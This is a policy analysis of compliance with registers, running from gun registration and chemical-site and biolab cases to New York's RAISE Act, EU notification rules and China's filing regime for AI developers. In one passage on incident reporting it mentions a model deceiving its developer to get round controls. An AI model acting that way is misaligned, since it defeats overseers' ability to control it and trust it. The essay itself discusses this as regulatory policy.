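In 2016 interviewers asked a national sample of American prisoners whether they had a gun during their offence and how they got it. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) estimates that 287,400 prisoners had one. Of these, 43 percent got the gun on the street or from the underground market, and 25 percent from family or friends or as a gift. Another 7 percent found it at the scene, and 6 percent stole it. Only 7 percent, or about 20,000 people, bought it from a licensed dealer under their own name.

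Most American states have no general gun register, so this evidence is about a related choice, whether people who later committed crimes had obtained their guns in a way that recorded their names. Few had, but only about one in five had obtained the gun because they planned to use it in the crime. The others may have avoided dealers because the law barred them from buying, or because a relative had a spare pistol.

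Prisoners may have lied to protect their suppliers, and the survey misses everyone who wasn't caught. If dealers' records help the police make arrests, people who bought from dealers will be over-represented in prison, and their true share among armed criminals will be below 7 percent.

### Screening or evasion?

A low registered share can mean that dangerous people with guns evade the register. It can also mean that licensing works, because officials turn away dangerous applicants, leaving only fairly safe people to register.

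Suppose 100 dangerous people want guns in a country that screens applicants. Ten pass the checks and register. Officials refuse the other 90, of whom 60 give up and 30 buy guns on the street. That leaves 40 dangerous people with guns, 25 percent of them registered. In a country without screening, all 100 get guns and 25 register. The registered share is the same, but screening has kept 60 people from getting guns. Crime-gun figures can't show this, because people who never got a gun don't appear in them.

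In Canada, officials have to approve every gun licence, and the RCMP's *2025 Commissioner of Firearms Report* (2026) describes how they keep monitoring licence holders and can suspend or revoke a licence. Since April 2025, anyone convicted of violence against a partner or family member has been ineligible. Of the people accused of gun homicides in 2024, 60 percent had a criminal record, so many would probably have struggled to get a licence.

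Mauser uses the screening explanation to argue that licensed owners are safe. From 2001 to 2015, an average of 13 licence holders a year were accused of gun homicide, or 0.67 per 100,000, compared with 1.43 per 100,000 adult men. But the rate for men appears to be all gun homicides, including unsolved ones, divided by the number of adult men. An unsolved killing by a licence holder would then raise the men's rate but not the licence holders' rate, so the real gap is probably smaller.

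Evasion matters too, since most of the accused had a gun without a valid licence for it. A register that only recorded AI developers would refuse nobody, so refusals could not explain a low share of dangerous developers on it.

### When registering is a confession

Some people can register only by admitting to a crime. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a man charged under the National Firearms Act with possessing an unregistered gun. The act covered machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and a few other weapons that Congress associated with gangsters.

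Someone who made or acquired such a weapon through the official procedure, which involved a tax, fingerprints and a certificate from the local police chief, did not have to register it separately, but almost everyone else who had one did. The owner had to state on the form his name and address, where he kept the weapon and whether he had a felony conviction. The duty to register therefore fell mainly on people who had already broken the act, and a truthful form would have given prosecutors much of their case.

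The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves. The Court held, by seven votes to one, that a proper claim of this privilege was a "full defense" to charges of failing to register a gun and of possessing an unregistered one.

The ruling was narrower than critics of gun registers sometimes suggest. The Court did not strike down the act, because a few people, such as someone who found an abandoned gun, could register without admitting to an offence. It also said that Congress could still regulate and tax firearms. The justices objected to questions aimed at a small group whom the state already suspected of crime, which they distinguished from general duties such as filing a tax return.

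Requiring every owner of a common rifle to register is more like requiring a tax return than a confession, at least until the deadline. After that, someone like Robert Bevis, the Illinois dealer who refused to file late, could argue that registering amounts to confessing, as it did in *Haynes*.

### Congress changes who files

Congress rewrote the act later in 1968 to remove the defects that *Haynes* had exposed, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Freed* (1971). Under the new version, manufacturers, importers and makers register the weapons they produce or import. Anyone transferring a weapon registers it to the recipient, and the transfer is legal only after officials approve it. Someone who already has an unregistered weapon cannot register it himself, and possessing it is a crime.

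Congress also barred prosecutors from using the information in a registration as evidence that the person who supplied it had committed an offence before or at the time of filing. The government's lawyer added that, in practice, the tax agency did not pass filings to other authorities.

The defendants in *Freed*, who had hand grenades, argued that the new system still forced people to incriminate themselves, partly because California banned grenades and a record might be used against them in future. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that a lawful recipient supplies a photograph and fingerprints, but these make his possession legal, and that the privilege against self-incrimination does not protect "a career of crime about to be launched".

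The Court also held that prosecutors did not have to prove the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered. It reasoned that hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that having hand grenades "is not an innocent act". That reasoning is less convincing for hunting rifles, which many people own without suspecting that a new law covers them.

Congress had in effect stopped asking criminals to register. The rewritten act relies on lawful sellers to file when they transfer a gun, much as other gun registers have been filled through registration tied to transactions. A gangster with an unregistered machine gun has no way to register it, but he can go to prison for having it.

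### Why companies can't use this defence

American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court established this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), in which a company officer refused to hand over corporate records. The Court reasoned that the state creates corporations and can therefore demand to see their books. Later rulings extended the rule to labour unions and even to a three-person law firm.

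In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule even to companies controlled by one man. Randy Braswell had run his business in his own name for 15 years before he incorporated it. When a grand jury demanded the records of his two companies, he argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally. The only other directors were his wife and his mother, who had no say in the business. The Court ruled against him five to four. If he had never incorporated, he could have tried to show that producing the records would incriminate him.

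He did get some protection. Prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had personally handed over the records, but they could still use the contents. Courts continue to apply the rule, and a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) quotes a district judge who extended it to limited liability companies.

An AI company therefore could not use *Haynes* to excuse a failure to register, even if its filing would reveal a crime. An officer who had to sign a new statement on the registration form might have an argument, since Braswell had to produce only existing records and did not have to testify. But if signing would incriminate that officer, the company could presumably have someone else sign. A person who trained a model alone, without forming a company, might still claim the privilege, but would be unlikely to meet a threshold such as New York's $500 million in yearly revenue.

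In the earlier model of an owner's decision, a valid claim of privilege would reduce F, the penalty for not registering, to zero. A company can't claim the privilege, but it may still decide to risk the penalty.

### What does being unregistered signal?

As the earlier example of 1,000 owners suggested, a register can help the police find dangerous people who avoid it. Now suppose a country has 100,000 gun owners, of whom 1,000 are dangerous, and only 2 percent of the dangerous ones register. That leaves 980 dangerous owners off the register. If 60 percent of the other 99,000 owners register, 39,600 of them are missing too, and the dangerous share of the unregistered is

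980 ÷ (980 + 39,600) = 2.4 percent

If 99 percent of the others register, only 990 of them are missing:

980 ÷ (980 + 990) = 49.7 percent

About half of unregistered owners are then dangerous, compared with 1 in 100 of all owners. As the table shows, the dangerous share of unregistered owners rises slowly until compliance is nearly complete.

| Other owners who register | Other owners missing | Dangerous share of the unregistered |
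|---|---|---|
| 15% | 84,150 | 1.2% |
| 60% | 39,600 | 2.4% |
| 80% | 19,800 | 4.7% |
| 88% | 11,880 | 7.6% |
| 95% | 4,950 | 16.5% |
| 99% | 990 | 49.7% |

Being unregistered suggests that an owner is dangerous only if dangerous owners stay off the register more often than others. Among dangerous owners, 98 percent stay off it. If 40 percent of other owners do too, being unregistered multiplies the odds that someone is dangerous by 2.45 (98 ÷ 40). If only 1 percent of others do, it multiplies the odds by 98. In that second case, if half the dangerous owners registered, the dangerous share of the unregistered would fall from about 50 to 34 percent. Evasion by dangerous people therefore makes absence from the register more informative, although the register then lists fewer of them.

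None of this helps unless the police can find unregistered owners. Suppose they come across 5 percent of them each year, through searches and traffic stops, and that dangerous owners are no better at hiding than the rest. They find 49 dangerous people a year whether compliance is 60 or 99 percent, but the number of harmless owners they also have to deal with falls from 1,980 to about 50. If dangerous owners hide better, the share of dangerous people among those found will be lower than the table suggests. For AI, the equivalent task would be to spot an unregistered developer's data centre.

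### How close does compliance come?

Critics can reply that 99 percent compliance is unrealistic. Quebec has reached 81 percent at best, and the likely range for New York includes 15 percent. At 15 percent, an unregistered owner is barely more likely to be dangerous than any other owner. Even at the 88 percent estimated for Australia's guns, only 7.6 percent of unregistered owners would be dangerous.

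Mauser cites police estimates that 25 to 60 percent of guns in Australia and New Zealand are outside the registration system. He also argues that Canadians who refused to register enlarged the black market and the "grey" market of informal sales. Guns that their owners can't legally sell may well end up in those markets, but he doesn't measure how many did.

The assumed number of dangerous owners also matters. If only 100 of the 100,000 owners were dangerous, and 2 percent of them registered, then 99 percent compliance by everyone else would leave 98 dangerous people among 1,097 unregistered owners, or 9 percent. The rarer dangerous owners are, the closer everyone else's compliance has to be to 100 percent before being unregistered is a useful sign of danger.

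These objections are strong for guns people already own. They are weaker for weapons under the rewritten National Firearms Act, since a lawful buyer can't take possession until the seller has registered the weapon. They also don't settle what would happen if the law applied to a small group of companies that officials could check one by one.

### Acting before anyone gets hurt

Defenders of registration argue that it helps even if many gun owners don't comply. Because failing to register is a separate offence, the police can arrest someone they find with an unregistered gun before he shoots anybody.

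Possession offences can do this on a large scale. In 2016, about 66,000 American prisoners were serving time mainly for a weapons offence, according to Alper and Glaze. About two-thirds of them had a gun during the offence, but only about one in seven showed, pointed or fired it. So roughly 35,000 people were in prison mainly for a weapons offence in which they had a gun but didn't use it. Canadian police recorded 20,203 incidents of weapon possession in 2024, up from 11,242 ten years earlier, though Perreault notes that the data don't separate guns from other weapons.

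These totals are weak evidence about registration itself. Prosecutors can bring many possession cases without a register, because the law bans some people, such as felons, from having any gun. In Canada, 80 percent of those accused of gun homicides had no valid licence for the type of gun used. Officers who had found them with the gun beforehand could have charged most of them with unlicensed possession. A registration offence adds more where the law doesn't also require a licence, as would be the case if AI developers only had to register.

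The police also have to charge people with the offence, which they rarely did in New York after the SAFE Act. More charges would not necessarily have caught more of the people who were dangerous, because so few owners complied that an unregistered rifle most likely belonged to someone who was just reluctant to register.

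## How well do registers of companies, laboratories and hazardous sites work?

Registers of organisations can have gaps as large as those in gun registers. The US Department of Homeland Security did not know about a fertilizer plant in West, Texas, until it exploded in 2013. In 2022, a city inspector in Reedley, California, found a laboratory that had neither a licence nor the state registration it needed. In 2025, when the Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report who owned them, it had received about half the reports it expected.

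The fertilizer plant and most of the missing companies had probably overlooked the rule or put off obeying it, but the man who ran the laboratory was hiding.

### The fertilizer plant in West

In 2007 the department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which covered sites that held more than a set amount of any of 322 chemicals. Each site had to send in a screening questionnaire. Officials used the answers to pick out the high-risk sites, which then needed a security plan. By 2015 about 37,000 sites had reported, and officials classed about 2,900 of them as high-risk, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.)

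The plant in West stored large amounts of ammonium nitrate and anhydrous ammonia but had not reported. On April 17, 2013, a fire there set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 260, according to the Chemical Safety Board (2016), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

Patrick Meehan, who chaired a congressional hearing that August, put the number of unreported sites in the thousands. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, thought there might be tens of thousands (House Committee on Homeland Security, *West Fertilizer, Off the Grid*, 2014). Neither gave a source. If 3,000 sites were missing in addition to the 37,000 that reported, the compliance rate was about 93 percent, and if 20,000 were missing, it was 65 percent. Both rates are far above New York's rate for assault weapons, although the 37,000 includes any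 sites that reported only after the department went looking for them.

Thompson, who had drafted the original legislation, blamed the fact that firms had to learn about the rule from the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of regulations. A large chemical company employs people to read it, and trade associations inform their members, but a small independent plant may have no such staff and belong to no association. He was describing small sites in general, and West's managers may have known about the rule and neglected it. Deliberate concealment seems unlikely, since a fertilizer distributor needs customers to find it.

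Registering the plant might not have prevented the explosion, because the standards dealt with terrorism and Meehan thought an attack was unlikely to be the cause. Thompson argued that registration could still have saved lives if the department had passed information about the site to local firefighters, who by his count made up 12 of the dead. Before sharing that information, the department would have had to class the plant as high-risk.

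After the explosion the department stepped up its search for sites that should have reported, according to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2015). President Obama had ordered federal agencies to share more information about chemical sites, so officials could look for plants on one agency's list but not another's. Comparing lists works well for firms that aren't hiding, since a plant that skipped one form may have filed another, but less well for sites exempt from filing any. GAO found that the government had no way of fully knowing which sites held ammonium nitrate, partly because of industry exemptions and poor information sharing with the states (PBS, 2014).

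Many of the sites that did report got an important number wrong. Those that could release a toxic cloud had to calculate how far away it could still kill or seriously injure people. GAO checked a sample and estimated that 44 percent of about 6,400 such sites had misreported the distance. In one example the site gave 0.9 miles and the correct figure was 2.4, which makes the area at risk about seven times larger:

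(2.4 ÷ 0.9)<sup>2</sup> = 7.1

The department did not check figures from sites it hadn't classed as high-risk for a toxic release, so a plant that understated the distance could escape scrutiny as a result. The 44 percent covers honest errors as well as any deliberate ones. By 2019 the department had carried out GAO's recommendations on the problem, according to Senate testimony by Anderson (2019), a GAO official.

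### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that had supposedly stood empty for more than a decade. Inside she found freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 laboratory mice, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.)

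The United States has no general register of private laboratories. Federal rules apply mainly to laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens or do research with federal money. California required the company in the warehouse to have a laboratory licence and to be registered as a producer of medical waste, but it had neither. The committee concluded that nobody knows how many other such laboratories exist, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate.

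The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, had left Canada after a court there ordered him and his associates to pay C$330 million for stealing American cattle-breeding technology, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. In California he concealed his involvement by calling himself David He, obtaining false identity documents and running the business through several companies.

Yet the business left plenty of traces. It sold more than a million COVID tests for nearly $4 million, according to the Justice Department's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*. It hired some workers through a public job agency in Fresno County that pays employers substantial subsidies. Respected American laboratories had supplied many of the pathogens. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a related Chinese company on its register, at a Fresno address that Zhu's firm had used.

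Outsiders had seen the operation before Harper did. In mid-2022 a customer sued over the tests and obtained a court-ordered inspection of the firm's earlier site in Fresno. The inspection found mice, and pathogens stored in juice and soda containers. Zhu then moved the firm to Reedley and renamed it.

After Harper reported the warehouse, federal agencies were slow to take up the case. The FBI closed its inquiry after about two months because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction there. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) visited in May 2023 and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents from container labels, but tested none of them. The House committee called the CDC's response unacceptable, and Newsweek reported that the agency "strongly disputes" the criticism.

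The danger the laboratory posed is also in dispute. The committee raised the possibility of Ebola because local officials said they had seen a freezer labeled "Ebola", but no photograph was available and the officials had already destroyed the contents. The Justice Department said that the FDA, CDC and FBI had determined that the mice and pathogens were left over from a failed attempt to make COVID tests and posed no risk to humans. The agencies' explanation fits the rest of Zhu's business better, though nobody can now check the vials.

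In 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on 12 counts of fraud, selling misbranded medical devices and lying to the FDA. None of the counts was for failing to register or license the laboratory. The judge postponed sentencing in August to allow a motion for a new trial, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). Sentencing was postponed again in October, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

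By then police had found more of his materials. On January 31, 2026, they searched a house in Las Vegas after a cleaner reported three refrigerators and beakers of reddish liquid in the garage, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. Slides from the Nevada Office of Emergency Management describe an attempt to open a laboratory elsewhere in the city and say the materials were moved from there to the house in late 2023, about two years before the search.

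The Washington Examiner's *An alleged illegal biological lab was found in Vegas* describes property records that list a company in Zhu's name as the owner of the house. The Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026) reports that Reedley's city manager said anyone searching records on Google could have made the connection.

The Las Vegas discovery also now looks less alarming. The FBI tested 15 of 1,266 samples. KTNV, a local television station, reported that most of the items were consistent with parts for test kits, and that the FBI saw no sign of a continuing threat to the public. Federal prosecutors charged the property manager with illegally possessing a gun but later dropped the case, according to MCAC's *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation* (2026).

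### Company ownership reports

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. It required most companies created by a filing with a state to tell the Treasury who controlled them or owned at least 25 percent. Each report gave these people's names, dates of birth, addresses and the number of an identity document for each. Anyone who wilfully failed to report risked up to two years in prison. The Act exempted 23 kinds of organisation, including banks and insurers, and most of the companies it still covered were small businesses.

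The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) started accepting reports on January 1, 2024. Companies that already existed had a year to file, and those formed during 2024 had 90 days. FinCEN expected 32.6 million companies to report in the first year, according to the Journal of Accountancy, but said the number was hard to estimate. The counts below come from the Journal of Accountancy (2024), The Tax Adviser's *BOI update*, PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports* and Treasury OIG's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026). (OIG is the Treasury's inspector general.)

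| Date | Reports filed | Share of 32.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 2.7 million | 8% |
| November 2024 | 6.5 million | 20% |
| Early December 2024 | 9.5 million | 29% |
| End of 2025 | Over 16 million | 49% |

Nobody knows how many companies would have met the deadline, because a federal court suspended the reporting requirement on December 3, 2024. Reports were arriving at about a million a week. At that pace the total would have been about 14 million by January 1, or 42 percent, though a last-minute rush like the one in Illinois could have raised it.

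The courts had lifted that order and a second one like it by mid-February 2025. But on March 2 the Treasury announced that it would not penalise American companies, and later that month it exempted them from reporting. Foreign companies, which still have to report, account for only about 15,000 of the 16 million reports. American companies must have filed nearly all the rest before the exemption, since they had no reason to file afterwards. The true compliance rate may be a little below 49 percent, because the total can include reports from companies formed in 2025.

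New companies did better than old ones. The Tax Adviser reported that many of the 6.5 million reports in November came from businesses formed that year. FinCEN expected about 5 million new companies a year, so roughly 3 million had passed their 90-day deadline by then. If all of those had filed, the other 3.5 million reports came from older companies, of which about 11 percent had filed:

3.5 million ÷ 32.6 million = 11 percent

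The older companies still had almost two months left, so they weren't yet breaking the law. Some were probably just putting it off.

Others hadn't heard of the rule or didn't understand it. Nydia Velázquez, a member of Congress from New York, said that many businesses were unaware of it. By the end of 2025 FinCEN had opened more than 355,000 help requests, and its list of common questions had grown past 120. When one cooperative asked whether it had to file, FinCEN explained the regulations but didn't rule on individual cases. Fraudsters also posed as a government body and demanded information or money, so an owner who had received one of their letters might well have thrown away a genuine notice.

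Nobody knows how many of the missing companies were concealing criminals. With more than 16 million reports outstanding, investigators could learn almost nothing from a company's failure to file. A criminal could also file and name somebody else as the owner. Zhu had used stand-in shareholders and directors in Canada for years, according to the court there.

FinCEN had a big advantage over a police officer looking for an unregistered rifle. A company is created by filing with a state, so every company missing from FinCEN's register is on a state's list. One person suggested collecting ownership information in companies' annual filings, which would have made it a form of transaction-linked registration. FinCEN had already considered and rejected this because it expected the states' data to be inconsistent.

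### How the missing came to light

Officials learned about the plant in West from an explosion, the laboratory in Fresno from a customer's lawsuit, the one in Reedley from a local inspector, and the materials in Las Vegas from a cleaner. No register, or comparison between registers, revealed any of the four first. We can't calculate a detection rate from these cases, because the plants that Homeland Security found by comparing lists got no news coverage, and laboratories that nobody has found can't be counted.

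An organisation leaves more evidence than a gun owner does, but the evidence is useful only if somebody looks at it. Zhu had staff, customers, bank accounts and suppliers, any of which might have exposed him. Several employees testified that they knew their work was wrong but feared that they would lose their jobs and that Zhu would hurt them. He had chosen people without relevant experience, such as supermarket workers and phone salespeople, who would not ask questions. Inspectors got inside only because of a dissatisfied customer, and customers complain about bad products more readily than about missing licences.

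Suppliers might have been a better check. The House committee pointed out that Americans must show photo identification to buy cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, but not to buy most pathogens. An identification rule would probably have helped, though Zhu could have shown his papers in the name of David He. A supplier that also checked for a state laboratory licence would have been harder to fool.

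The right remedy depends on why a business hasn't registered. A letter may be enough for a fertilizer plant that doesn't know the rule, and a firm deadline may be enough for a company that keeps putting off the form. Neither would have made Zhu register, because he already had good reasons to avoid officials. Because he worked through companies, he could not have used the privilege against self-incrimination to withhold their records, but that helps investigators only after they have found the business.

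The largest AI developers are more like big chemical companies than gun owners. They need banks, suppliers and government permits to keep operating, like the Canadian gun dealers who claimed more banned rifles than officials had expected. A start-up with a few employees is more like the millions of small companies that hadn't filed a month before their deadline. A developer who works through shell companies under a false name could escape notice for years, as Zhu did, unless he needed something that only a careful seller could supply.

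Getting a large company onto a register is also easier than getting accurate information from it. The chemical sites that misreported their distances had all filed the required reports. GAO found the errors because it could redo the calculation using a method the department had published. A regulator would find it harder to check an AI developer's description of a model's dangerous capabilities.

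## What do the first registration rules for AI developers require?

New York's register will list who a large AI developer is, who owns it and whom officials should call, but it need not include anything about the developer's models. The European Union requires developers to notify it of each very large model, and China requires providers to file chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. The US government has no compulsory register, only a voluntary framework that it has not published. Nobody can yet calculate a compliance rate for any of these systems.

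### New York's disclosure statement

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even partly, unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

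According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York
- for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did in the past five years
- for a publicly traded company, anyone who owns 50 percent or more
- three people whom officials can contact.

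The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The section leaves unclear whether the list will name the developers' owners.

Many filings by large listed companies will probably list no owner, because few of these companies have a single shareholder with half the stock. Private companies have to reveal much more.

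New York's statement doesn't have to include a model's size, training or known capabilities, all of which Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly had proposed requiring. DIGIT can ask for more, however. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* points out that DIGIT has broad power to write rules, which California's agency lacks.

The state gets information about danger in other ways. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, every three months, send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The act exempts those incident reports from the state's freedom-of-information law, so the public will not see them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies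 Report Disasters* (2026).

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. The portal requires a login, and neither the act nor the state's announcement names any company that must register or has registered. There is no record from other states to compare. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, but Morrison Foerster notes that California's law has no equivalent of the disclosure statement.

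### Who has to file?

The act classifies developers by training computation and revenue, according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). A frontier developer is a person or organisation that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting its affiliates. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

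The table applies these tests to some invented developers, all of which work in New York.

| Developer | Trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup>? | Revenue in 2026, with affiliates | Must file in January 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | Yes | $5 billion | Yes |
| Research subsidiary with no sales, owned by a large retailer | Yes | $20 billion | Yes |
| Start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales | Yes | $0 | No |
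| Company whose sales are about to take off | Yes | $400 million | No |
| Software firm that builds on another company's model | No | $2 billion | No |
| Government laboratory | Yes | None | No |

The start-up may be as capable as the chatbot company, but money from investors isn't revenue. A secretive developer that sells nothing therefore doesn't have to register, unless it has an affiliate with large sales, and officials would learn nothing from its absence from the list. In the earlier calculation, a missing gun owner became more suspicious as compliance rose, but that applies only to people whom the law requires to register.

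The rules also leave a gap for the company with growing sales. If it earned $400 million in 2026 and earns $5 billion in 2027, it doesn't have to file until January 2028. It could train and release several models before then.

The government laboratory is exempt because the act's definition of a person covers only nongovernmental bodies. Accredited universities doing academic research are exempt too. The act is less clear on whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is covered, since the count of 10<sup>26</sup> operations includes the original training run.

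An earlier version of the act defined large developers by computing power, but the amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. A revenue test has advantages, since accountants audit revenue, tax authorities already know it, and the companies that earn the most from AI tend to have the most users. But a test based on computing power alone could have covered the start-up.

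A small frontier developer must still publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys it. The act defines deploying as making the model available to a third party, other than for evaluation. A developer with no sales that keeps its model to itself only has to report critical safety incidents. Most of these involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So the state might first hear of such a developer after something has gone badly wrong.

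Outsiders can't easily list the companies that should register either. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic must. That is plausible, but developers don't always reveal how much computation they used, and a company that learns to build equally capable models with less computation could fall below the threshold without shrinking. If six companies are covered and five file, the compliance rate is 83 percent, but a reader of the public list can't tell whether the sixth has ignored the law or has never trained a large enough model.

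### Is $1,000 a day enough?

A large developer that doesn't file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. The same amount applies for each day it fails to correct false information. A full year of daily penalties, $365,000, is tiny beside the revenue threshold:

$365,000 ÷ $500 million = 0.073 percent

A company with revenue just above the threshold takes in that much in less than seven hours.

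DIGIT can also charge an amount equal to any assessments the company owes, meaning its share of the office's running costs. This part may matter more than the daily penalty. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five developers share the bill equally. Each owes $2 million. If the daily penalty were the only sanction, a company could save money by staying off the register, even if it were certain to be caught:

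$2 million − $365,000 = $1.635 million saved

Charging a developer the unpaid assessment as well removes what it would save by not registering. Its competitors would also have a reason to report it. If one of the five doesn't register and the other four have to cover the whole $10 million, each pays $2.5 million a year instead of $2 million, and could save the difference by telling DIGIT about the missing company. New York's gun owners had no such financial incentive, because they paid nothing extra when their neighbours didn't register.

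Law firms differ on whether failing to file the disclosure statement can bring a bigger penalty than $1,000 a day. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the law allowed before the amendment. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) counts failure to file among those violations. Morrison Foerster says the attorney general's penalties cover publication, reporting, false statements and breaches of a developer's own framework, and treats the $1,000 a day separately. If Wiley is right, the most a company could owe for its first year, apart from assessments, is $1.365 million.

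In the earlier model of the decision to register, a company that was certain to be caught and saw a 5 percent chance that filing would harm it did better to stay away if the harm exceeded $7.3 million. With the larger penalty, the break-even harm is $27.3 million:

$1.365 million ÷ 5% = $27.3 million

Even that is modest for a company of this size. But 5 percent is probably far too high for a well-known developer, because the figure should include only the risk that filing adds. Officials can already find out its name and address, and that it builds AI models, without the form. If filing adds half a percentage point of risk, the daily penalty alone would be enough to deter unless the harm exceeded $73 million. The list of owners is the most sensitive part of the form, and a private company with an investor who wants to stay anonymous might see more risk in it.

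A well-known company would risk embarrassment as well as a fine by not registering. Journalists and customers will be able to look for its name on the public list, and a missing name would be awkward for a company that advertises its attention to safety. The big developers also now seem to accept the law. 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the act for a year and then expressed support about a month after Hochul signed it. Their support may be partly tactical, but gun owners showed no comparable shift after the SAFE Act.

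The law has a drafting flaw that a reluctant company might try to exploit. The ban on operating without a statement refers to a "frontier model", which the act defines, but the penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", which the act doesn't define. A court would probably read the two clauses together, though a lawyer could argue the point for months.

A company that expects courts to strike down the law may also prefer to delay registering. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a White House official has complained of "a patchwork of conflicting state laws", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Waiting 90 days for a court to act would cost the company at most $90,000 in daily penalties. Some Canadian gun owners are also waiting for their Supreme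 Court to rule, but they are anonymous and part of a large group.

It is unclear how vigorously New York will pursue a missing company. Chip Dispatch reports that a state spokesperson declined to detail the enforcement actions the state might take. DIGIT hired its first full-time employee in September 2026. EconoTimes reports that on November 17 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, with hiring still under way. A small staff can telephone half a dozen companies, but checking what those companies write about catastrophic risk takes more people and different skills.

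### The European Union's notification rule

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. That threshold is a tenth of New York's, and the Act has no revenue test. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*. Notice can therefore fall due before training ends.

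A provider can be a company, an individual or a public authority, and it doesn't have to charge for the model. The start-up and the government laboratory in the table could therefore both have to notify the Commission, but only if they place a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that this also applies to providers outside the EU. A developer anywhere that keeps its model to itself and sells no service based on it can probably stay out of both the European and New York systems.

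If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has told it about, it can also designate the model itself and add it to its list, according to EY (2025). A provider that thinks its model is harmless can notify the Commission and argue against the classification at the same time. That gives a reluctant company a lawful way to object, which owners of newly banned guns didn't have when they registered.

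The EU's penalties are much heavier than New York's. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €500 million in turnover, both limits equal €15 million, which is more than 40 times what New York's daily penalty would add up to over a year. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. Because of the fixed amount, even a developer with no revenue could be fined up to €15 million.

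The notification rule has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's AI Office couldn't enforce it until August 2, 2026. Three weeks later, the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

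Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, so the AI Office must have had some idea of who they were, though it could have learned this from notifications, published papers or the news. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the Commission does not seem to have done so yet. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission also declined to comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU. Outsiders therefore can't tell who has notified the Commission, or who should have but hasn't.

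The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. It could learn through any of these about a provider that has not notified it. A whistleblower is more likely than a customer to know about an unreleased model.

### China's filings

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A provider must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering such a service to the public. Officials can reject a filing, so the process is closer to licensing than to registration.

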